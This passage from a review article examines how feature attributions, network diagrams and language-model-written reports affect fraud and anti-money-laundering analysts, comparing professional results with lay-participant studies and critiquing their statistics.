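The proof also makes the agreement between the simulation and the experiment less informative. A well-trained simulation that already has the transaction details and the score should gain nothing from any feature attribution, however good, so a null result was likely from the start. Martin and colleagues suggest that simulations could have helped the researchers choose better explanations before the experiment. This may be true for explanations that add information from outside the model, such as how often similar warnings had proved right in the past. The simulation without transaction details is more useful for choosing between attribution methods, because it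 at least distinguished LIME from the other two.

Guo and colleagues propose a more direct test, which measures whether explanations improve predictions when added to the decisions people made without them. Feedzai could run this test on the fraud data by computing explanations for the 500 orders that the analysts reviewed with only the score, then checking whether the analysts' decisions and the explanations together predict fraud better than the decisions alone.

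### Explanations of true and false alerts

Analysts can use explanations to spot the model's mistakes only if explanations of false alerts look different from those of real fraud. Two computational studies have examined whether they do.

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* used a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Its models flagged at most about 1 percent of legitimate transactions and caught roughly 80 percent of the fraud. Because fraud was so rare, at least four in five alerts were false. The three largest SHAP values made up about 54 percent of the total attribution for true alerts and 55 percent for false ones, so the share held by the top three features gave almost no indication of whether an alert was right. This measure doesn't show which features were in the top three, however, so true and false alerts could still have been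 flagged for quite different reasons.

In *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications* (2022), Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues used the SHAP values of all the features. They sorted a model's alerts into clusters, first by the raw features and then by the SHAP values, and checked how well the clusters separated true alerts from false ones. The score they used is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance.

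| Dataset | Raw features | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| German credit | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Fraud at a Luxembourg bank | 0.047 | −0.017 |

SHAP values did better on the three public datasets but worse on the bank's fraud data, and every score was close to zero. Arslan and colleagues also searched for simple rules that pick out false alerts. On the bank's data, the ten best rules were about equally good with either kind of input, but the best 50 were better with SHAP values. They conclude that SHAP values are promising for filtering out false alerts automatically.

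The bank's alerts were very unlike an analyst's queue, though. The best rules found groups in which false alerts were 50 times as common as among alerts overall, so at most about 2 percent of all alerts were false. In the merchant's review band, by contrast, about 85 percent of the orders are legitimate.

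## How the analysts' results compare with those of lay participants

Results from three analysts at one merchant cannot show how people in general respond to explanations. Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on other tasks. The best current summary of those experiments is a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles into one estimate. All of the studies measured how often people made the right decision.

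Haag reports each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individuals' accuracy.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI support with explanations against no support (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI support with explanations against AI support alone (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
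| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with explained AI support does better than about 70 percent of people working alone. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than about 54 percent of people who see only the AI's output, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The explanation therefore adds very little to the benefit people get from the AI's output.

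Feature attributions, the type of explanation the fraud analysts saw, did slightly better than the average explanation, but the differences between types were not significant (p = 0.49).

Haag also used a standard checklist to rate how far flaws in each study could have distorted its result, for example unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the experiment. The gain from explanations was largest in the four studies with the worst rating. Without those four, the effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer significant. (The published p-value of 0.02 for the middle group does not fit its interval, which includes zero.)

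The participants judged whether mushrooms were edible, whether strawberries were rotten, whether hotel reviews were fake and whether borrowers would repay a loan. Most such tasks need no professional training, although one article reports tests on medical staff as well as the public. Haag does not break the results down by expertise. The meta-analysis also includes the experiments by Bansal, Buçinca and Chen and their colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results.

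Haag's review includes neither fraud experiment. Haag excluded studies that, like these two, put the same people through several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect results in the next.

### When the advice is wrong half the time

Explanations can do harm in some settings even if their average effect is close to zero. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested feature explanations with a model that was right only half the time. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and asked them whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered first, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. The model's answer came with a SHAP explanation for 102 of them.

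The original model, a random forest, was 98 percent accurate. The researchers altered some of its inputs to produce obvious mistakes and chose the cases so that it was right on half of them.

After seeing the model's advice, the average participant corrected 0.6 wrong answers and abandoned 1.0 right ones over the twelve cars, so the advice lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The published correlations imply that people with explanations abandoned about 0.3 more right answers than people without them and corrected about 0.1 more wrong ones. A simple test gives p-values of about 0.14 for the first difference and 0.58 for the second, so the experiment does not show that explanations changed how often people followed correct or incorrect advice.

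Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a statistical model of what the participants thought about the AI. People who saw explanations found it somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with abandoning more right answers. Transparency also had a direct link in the other direction:

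$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} = 0.173$$

These figures are in standard deviations. A positive total means that people who found the AI more transparent abandoned more right answers overall.

The experiment is better evidence about who over-relies on AI than about the effects of explanations. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not randomly assign how transparent the AI seemed. Someone inclined to trust computers may call the system transparent and also follow its bad advice, without either causing the other. The link from explanations to perceived transparency was only 0.192, and multiplying it by 0.173 gives 0.03, which is close to zero.

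### Accuracy, and what the score is worth

The estimated benefit of adding explanations to the score is similar for professionals and lay participants. Combining the two fraud experiments gave a gain of about 1.4 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.5 to +4.3. Haag's average effect for lay participants would be a gain of 0.9 points if individual accuracy in those studies had a standard deviation of 10 points. The similarity is weak evidence because the analysts' interval also includes losses and gains more than four times as large as the lay estimate.

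The model's output itself seems to affect analysts and lay participants differently. It usually helps lay participants. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), for example, people predicted incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. According to Haag's summary, the AI's predictions made them more accurate, but the explanations brought no significant further improvement. The fraud analysts did worse with the model's score in the first experiment and better in the second.

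Some simple algebra shows why this need not have anything to do with expertise. Suppose a person is right in a share $h$ of cases and the model in a share $a$. Their accuracy can change only where the two disagree. If the person switches to the model's answer in a share $r$ of those cases, without any skill at telling when the model is right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = r\,(a - h)$$

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people alone were right 46 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. If people switched to the model's answer in half of the cases where they disagreed with it, their accuracy would rise by 14.5 points. With the beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, where people scored 82 percent and the model 84, it would rise by one point. In the car experiment, anyone who was right more than half the time would lose accuracy by following the model.

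Fraud review is closer to the last two cases. In the reanalysis of the second fraud experiment by Martin and colleagues, the analysts had a PDR of 9.2 percent with the score alone, while the fraud model deciding the same orders by itself would have had 13.3 percent. Copying the model would have cost the merchant money, so the analysts could benefit only by using the score selectively.

Professionals gain a great deal when the model is much better than they are. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Alone, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time, and an AI that was right in about 79 percent of cases raised this by 21.5 points. In a separate experiment, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and an AI that was right 83 percent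 of the time raised their accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The physicians, who had more training but were also further behind their AI in accuracy, gained more.

### Time and confidence

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the fraud analysts down. Few lay studies were designed to measure speed, and Haag did not analyse it, so there is little to compare this with. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* describes an earlier experiment in which people responded more slowly as explanations became more complex, with no significant change in accuracy, which fits the analysts' results.

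However, explanations do not slow all professionals down. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. Workers at a Siemens factory checked pictures of electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. The factory workers took 5.0 seconds per image with the model's score alone and 4.9 seconds with a heatmap as well. The radiologists' speed did not change significantly either.

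The format of the explanations is a likely reason for the difference. A heatmap is laid over the picture that the worker has to inspect anyway, while the fraud analysts had an extra list to read below the transaction.

Explanations made the fraud analysts more confident in their decisions but no more accurate, and several studies of lay participants found the same result. The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues also became slightly more confident with heatmaps or written explanations from a language model, but they were no more accurate with them than with the AI's prediction alone.

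The physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Among lay participants, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. More informative confidence would help a fraud team, because analysts could escalate the orders they were unsure about and be more likely to choose the right ones. The published averages for the fraud analysts do not show whether their confidence improved in this way.

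### Following wrong advice

Lay participants often follow wrong advice, and a persuasive explanation can make this worse. When the AI was wrong about a mole, its prediction alone lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 points, and a prediction with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1. Written explanations also raised accuracy the most when the AI was right.

Feature explanations seem to have a weaker effect than predicted outcomes. In the pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants deciding about loans followed 62.0 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations, 62.5 percent with feature explanations, and 70.9 percent with predicted outcomes.

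Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians were correct only about one time in nine, so they had very few correct answers to lose. The lay participants, who were correct about seven times in ten, had far more. The physicians could have followed a good deal of wrong advice without any change in their accuracy, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

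Explanations have had mixed effects on other professionals. Senoner and colleagues report that factory workers overruled 96.9 percent of the model's wrong predictions when they had heatmaps, compared with 86.4 percent when they had the score alone. Radiologists overruled a smaller share with heatmaps (50.8 percent) than without them (57.7 percent).

There is no comparable figure for the fraud analysts, because the score they saw was not a recommendation to approve or decline. It is therefore unknown whether they resist wrong advice better than online workers do.

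### Is expertise the reason?

One plausible mechanism, proposed by Orson Xu, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). An experienced fraud analyst could plausibly work the same way as clinicians.

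Comparing analysts' results with those of lay participants requires both groups to do the same task. Xu and colleagues say that their two main experiments are not directly comparable because the physicians' task was much harder. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) has the same limitation, since its experts diagnosed skin diseases while its lay participants played blackjack.

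Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, and found more of them among the students (p = 0.037). This is better evidence, but the measure mixes deference with skill. A student who rejected a wrong suggestion and then gave a different wrong diagnosis would also count as deferential.

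Research on who gains from explanations is also divided:

- *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.
- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more accurate than predictions alone, but the gain was unrelated to experience (a correlation of −0.08 among 61 dermatologists).
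- *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on identifying birds in which deliberately wrong explanations lowered accuracy, especially for non-experts.

The bird experiment suggests that knowledge protects people from bad explanations. It provides less evidence about ordinary feature attributions, which show accurately or almost accurately what affected the score.

Fraud review also differs from typical lay tasks in ways unrelated to who does it.

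| | Fraud review | Car prices | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to detect | 15% fraudulent (50% in the first experiment) | Apparently half above $15,000 | Half melanoma |
| Information about the case | A page of order details | A limited set of features | One photograph |
| What the model provides | A score with no verdict | A verdict | A verdict with its confidence |
| Model compared with person | Costlier decisions than the analysts' | Right half the time, by design | Right 83% of the time, against 70% |
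| Cost of errors | Missed fraud costs several times more | Both errors count equally | Both errors count equally |

Any of these differences could change how people use an explanation. The income and school-grade tasks of Weerts and colleagues involved 5 and 13 features, so a list of attributions could cover every feature, while the analysts saw attributions for 6 of 111. Participants who earn a few cents for each correct answer, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, have no reason to worry more about one kind of mistake than the other, but an analyst at this merchant does.

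No published study seems to have compared professional fraud analysts with lay participants on the same fraud task. The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues comes closest, but it included too few professional analysts to show whether the two groups respond differently. Expertise is therefore one of several possible causes of any difference between the groups' results, and the evidence from fraud review is not enough to isolate its effect.

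### Can lay participants stand in for analysts?

The best argument for lay studies is their size. Haag's average effect might amount to about one percentage point of accuracy. Detecting that difference would take about 25,000 reviews in each of two conditions, given the analysts' accuracy of about 82 percent and the statistical error rates that Jesus and colleagues chose. At 45 seconds per order, each of the merchant's three analysts would need roughly 200 hours to complete the reviews.

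Lay studies can also assign each person to a single condition, which avoids the practice and carry-over effects that caused problems in both fraud experiments. Both groups can be used to test whether adding a feature attribution to a prediction makes people much more accurate. On that question, the lay studies available in 2021 correctly suggested that analysts would not gain much.

Senoner and colleagues argue that only experts doing their real work can give a realistic estimate of how much explanations help. In their own experiments, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of case) by 7.7 points for factory workers and 4.7 for radiologists. Both gains are much larger than the lay average, which supports their argument. A worker who knows the product can see whether a component is missing from the highlighted spot. Lay averages may therefore understate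 what experts gain from an explanation they can check at a glance.

Speed is another reason to test professionals. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), which covers text tasks, points out that skilled experts with unlimited time may have little to gain from AI. AI may instead help them reach the same decision sooner, so the paper recommends testing experts under time limits. Tests on online workers who are new to a task cannot show how much time a practised analyst would save.

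The task may matter as much as the participants. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, changing the task reversed which explanation most online workers preferred. A company that has to use lay participants should at least keep the real base rate of fraud, a score without a verdict, and unequal costs for the two kinds of error. Such a study could rule out poor explanations at low cost, but the company could not use it to estimate how much its own analysts would gain from the score or how long they would take to read the list.

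In other fields, professionals and lay participants can be given the same task, and Senoner and colleagues also gave their factory task to lay online workers. This is harder in fraud review, probably because real orders contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, which a merchant cannot show to strangers. Newly hired analysts would be a practical alternative to lay participants, since they are allowed to see the same data as their senior colleagues. Comparing new and senior analysts would also help answer whether less experienced users benefit more from explanations, a question Amarasinghe and colleagues left open.

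Another option is to test the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) did this by showing participants familiar handwritten digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Fraud analysts could similarly review orders from their own merchant and from one in an unfamiliar market, with and without explanations. If expertise makes explanations redundant, the explanations should help more with the unfamiliar orders.

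## From feature lists to case reports: explanations for financial-crime staff since 2025

The lists that the merchant's fraud analysts saw describe one transaction at a time. This is more useful for reviewing suspected stolen-card payments than money laundering, in which criminals pass money through several accounts to hide where it came from. Each transfer can look ordinary even when the overall pattern is suspicious, as when one account pays twenty others that all forward the money to the same place. A SHAP list might include the number of recent recipients, but it cannot show who they were or where the money went next.

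Since 2025, researchers and banks have tried two other kinds of explanation for staff who investigate fraud and money laundering. One shows how money moved through a network of accounts, and the other is a report written by a language model.

### Paths through a network of accounts

To explain a laundering alert as a network, software first turns the bank's records into a graph, with accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them. A graph neural network scores each transfer using its details and information about neighbouring accounts. A method called GNNExplainer then looks for a small set of arrows that is enough to reproduce the score, and an investigator can view this set as a diagram.

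Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, checked whether GNNExplainer picks out the right transfers. Their synthetic dataset held about 5.1 million transactions, and its documentation lists the laundering schemes hidden in it. They measured the overlap between the explanation $E$ and the documented scheme $D$ as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E \cap D|}{|E \cup D|}$$

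The average overlap was 21.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for simpler methods such as picking transfers at random. If the explanation and the scheme each contained ten transfers, this overlap would mean that they shared three or four, and an investigator would see those mixed with six or seven unrelated transfers. No investigators took part, so the study does not show whether such a diagram would help or mislead them.

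Cryptocurrency adds a difficulty, because many blockchains do not record which incoming payment funded a later outgoing one. *FlowShield* (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to link them. For a suspicious payment, the software finds money of the same kind that entered the sender's account within a set period beforehand. It adds up these earlier payments, starting with the oldest, until they cover a set share of the suspicious one. It then traces the money onwards from the recipient in the same way. A language model helps to detect laundering, and the system presents the linked payments as a diagram, a summary and a list of red flags.

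The resulting path is partly an assumption. Suppose an account receives 50 coins from a thief and 50 from an honest customer, then sends 50 coins on. The rule links the outgoing coins to whichever payment came first, although the blockchain does not record which payment they came from. An investigator who did not know the rule could mistake the arrow in the diagram for a recorded fact.

### The 2026 panel of anti-money-laundering professionals

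In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals with experience of cryptocurrency, anomaly detection or compliance to compare two kinds of explanation. Each person reviewed two suspicious cryptocurrency cases and saw both kinds for each. The first was a summary of the transaction's features. The second, which the researchers call path-level, was a written rationale that drew on expert knowledge and recent events.

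The "path" in this study is a chain of concepts, not accounts. A language model labels each transaction with a chain that runs from a broad type of anomaly through narrower subtypes to keywords. The software then picks the chain that best matches the transaction and related news. Because the matching formula does not use the detection model's output, the explanation may give a plausible reason for suspicion that is not the reason for the model's score.

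The participants rated each explanation on five-point scales covering seven qualities. Na and colleagues publish test statistics for six of them, omitting willingness to adopt the system, but no average ratings. The path-level version did better in all twelve comparisons. The table shows the size of each t-statistic, with p-values recalculated for a panel of 24.

| Quality | First case: t | p | Second case: t | p |
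|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.35 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| Usefulness | 3.34 | 0.003 | 4.24 | < 0.001 |
| Ease of use | 3.97 | < 0.001 | 3.02 | 0.006 |
| Consistency | 5.00 | < 0.001 | 4.46 | < 0.001 |
| Explainability | 6.86 | < 0.001 | 5.97 | < 0.001 |
| Clarity | 2.42 | 0.02 | 3.19 | 0.004 |

The researchers describe all the differences as significant at p < 0.001, but four of their published p-values are higher than that, and some do not match the t-statistics. Nine of the twelve recalculated differences remain significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction. The exceptions are the two differences in trust and the difference in clarity in the first case. The professionals clearly thought the path-level version explained more, but the evidence that they trusted it more is weak.

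These ratings do not show that anyone would make better decisions. The participants did not have to decide whether a case was laundering, and the researchers did not time them. Both cases were real anomalies, so the study could not test whether the more persuasive text would also lead people to accept a false alert. The merchant's fraud analysts had also become more confident, but not more accurate, with explanations.

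The comparison also changed several things at once, because only the path-level version had expert knowledge, background events and full sentences. A well-written paragraph about the same features might have earned much of the same praise.

### Reports written by language models

The simplest written explanation is a feature list put into sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A model scores each customer on 280 features, and TreeSHAP finds the ten that affected the score most. A language model receives these ten features with their values and contributions to the score, and is instructed to cite nothing else. It returns red flags, each with a reason and supporting evidence.

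The bank's analysts had first seen plots of the SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. An entry such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" means little to someone who did not build the model. The language model describes it as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term level.

A summary like this contains no more information about the customer than the list, and it can introduce mistakes. In a test on 20 confirmed mule accounts, evaluators rated the bank's chosen language model 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness. Errors among the three models tested included SHAP values overstated tenfold.

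The system then ran for a month with three full-time analysts, who confirmed 89 percent of its alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's earlier rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269.

This is a large improvement, but the narratives may not have contributed to it. The bank replaced its rules with the new detection model at the same time, and in earlier tests of the model, about 91 percent of the accounts above its alert threshold were mules. The measure also depends on the analysts' verdicts, so if a persuasive narrative led them to confirm a doubtful case, the confirmed share would rise even if the customer was innocent. The analysts said the narratives made reviewing easier, but Zhang and colleagues at OCBC give no review times and no results for alerts without a narrative.

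Other systems draft suspicious activity reports for investigators. American financial institutions must file these reports when they suspect crime, and the US authorities estimate that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several programs built on language models. Some look for particular signs of crime, such as unusual locations or payment patterns. Another writes a draft, and another checks it against the evidence and the reporting rules. An investigator then edits the draft.

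Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts. The researchers report time savings of about 61 percent, but they did not measure time. The investigators' average rating for efficiency was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the 1-to-5 scale, and the researchers divided this by five. With this method, even the worst possible rating would have counted as a saving of 20 percent.

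*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a different kind of written explanation for laundering alerts. The system cites the records behind its recommendation and adds counterfactual checks, which show what further evidence would change the recommendation. An investigator could use these checks as a list of things to look up next. This kind of explanation is closer than a feature list to the extra context the merchant's fraud analysts had asked for.

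### Agents that investigate the case

A language model can also gather the evidence itself. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for card fraud, first released as FAA. One program plans each step of the investigation, another writes code to retrieve the cardholder's transactions and draw charts, and a third interprets the charts. If a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, for instance, the system might map the past week's purchases to see whether the cardholder was travelling. The system stops investigating when further steps seem unlikely to change the assessment, then writes a report.

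The researchers tested the framework on two synthetic datasets. A language model read each report and decided whether the transaction was fraudulent. On balanced samples of 500 transactions, it caught at least 98 percent of the fraud, and nearly all the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. A harder test used the 1,500 transactions on which a conventional fraud model was least certain, the closest equivalent to the merchant's review band. Using the framework's verdicts for these cases raised the share of all fraud caught from 68.0 to 74.3 percent in one dataset and from 68.7 to 79.0 percent in the other.

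No fraud analysts took part. The team had no fraud expert available, so two other language models rated the evidence for relevance, novelty, logical fit and effect on suspicion. The study shows that the reports contain enough information for a language model to classify synthetic transactions correctly. The researchers did not test whether an analyst would read a report faster than the underlying records, or notice when it was wrong.

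Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, reported a less favourable result for a system that combines information about account networks, SHAP explanations and an investigating agent. The agent could look up the transaction, the fraud model's score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts' connections, and the most similar known cases. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale. The test used 60 synthetic transactions with mid-range scores, half of them fraudulent.

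The fraud model alone was right in 43 cases (71.7 percent) and the agent in 39 (65.0 percent). The agent changed the model's decision in eight cases, correcting two errors and introducing six. With so few changes, this split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), so the results do not show that the agent was worse. In this test, the agent's rationales did not reliably indicate whether its verdicts were right, since they were often coherent even when it had replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

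In one case, a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The fraud model gave the withdrawal a score of 0.677 out of 1, and the two largest SHAP values pointed towards fraud. The agent mentioned the score and the nine senders, but concluded that the payment was legitimate because it most resembled a legitimate past case. All eight changed decisions followed this pattern, and the agent never escalated a case, although it had the option.

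The two systems may have performed differently because Shuster and colleagues gave theirs long purchase histories to search, while most sending accounts in Sharma's data appear only once. Sharma also used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and a current model might assess the evidence better. Neither study included analysts, so it is unknown how often a person would have accepted the six mistaken rationales.

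### How crime-linkage analysts checked an AI

The closest evidence on how professionals use such tools comes from police work. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. For each offence, the tool listed the 20 others most likely to be linked. Coloured cells showed how much five features, such as distance and similarity of method, contributed to the probability of each link.

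The researchers tracked the analysts' eyes and mouse clicks over 16 sessions, most of which lasted between 75 and 120 minutes. The analysts looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they needed to look up the case in other databases. They looked next most often at geographical proximity and similarity of method, the features most familiar to them from their usual work. They looked at all five features at least occasionally. Further down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but kept checking the two familiar features.

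The analysts also compared the tool's suggestions with a behavioural matrix, a table of what the offender did in each crime. The matrix is part of their traditional method and does not depend on the AI. They opened it 279 times, and in 260 of those they compared the original offence with a single other crime. Use varied widely. One analyst opened it 38 times in one session, and another opened it six times in three sessions.

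The participants also noticed that one of the tool's charts showed incorrect data, and the researchers had to discard the results for that chart. This is good evidence that the participants examined the display critically. They had far more time to do so than the merchant's fraud analysts.

Woodhams and colleagues measured the analysts' attention and opinions, but not whether they made better decisions. Each list contained at least one crime truly linked to the original offence, but the researchers do not report how often the analysts identified it. The study also had no condition without the AI. The analysts found the tool easy to use but were divided on whether it made them more productive.

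### Trials with and without explanations

A search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 in which a group of fraud or anti-money-laundering staff decided cases both with and without explanations. The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues comes closest, but few of its participants were professional fraud analysts.

The conference paper *Explainable AI (XAI) Transparency for Financial Fraud Detection* (2025) reports more favourable results, with explanations making investigations 38 percent faster and ranked SHAP lists reducing false-positive escalations by 12 percent. The user study used a simulated analyst dashboard, and the abstract does not identify the participants or give their number. The data also included variables produced by principal component analysis, which blends the original details into abstract numbers that even an experienced analyst could not assess as reasons for suspicion.

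*The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) varied a system's accuracy and whether it provided explanations, and measured how much people trusted its output.

Gabani's survey of language models in fraud work, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), found a similar gap. Of 18 sources on fraud and investigation, it counts three with evidence from reviewers or other users. One is the card-fraud framework by Shuster and colleagues, although its evidence ratings came from language models. Another is an experiment on phishing warnings. The survey lists controlled results from reviewers among the evidence still needed to show that language models help them.

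A bank that already uses written explanations could run such a trial by hiding them for a random half of its alerts, timing each review, and checking the decisions against later evidence such as police orders. If 89 percent of decisions were right without explanations, detecting a rise to 94 percent would require about 530 alerts in each half, using the statistical error rates Jesus and colleagues chose. OCBC, at 302 alerts a month, would need about three and a half months to collect them.
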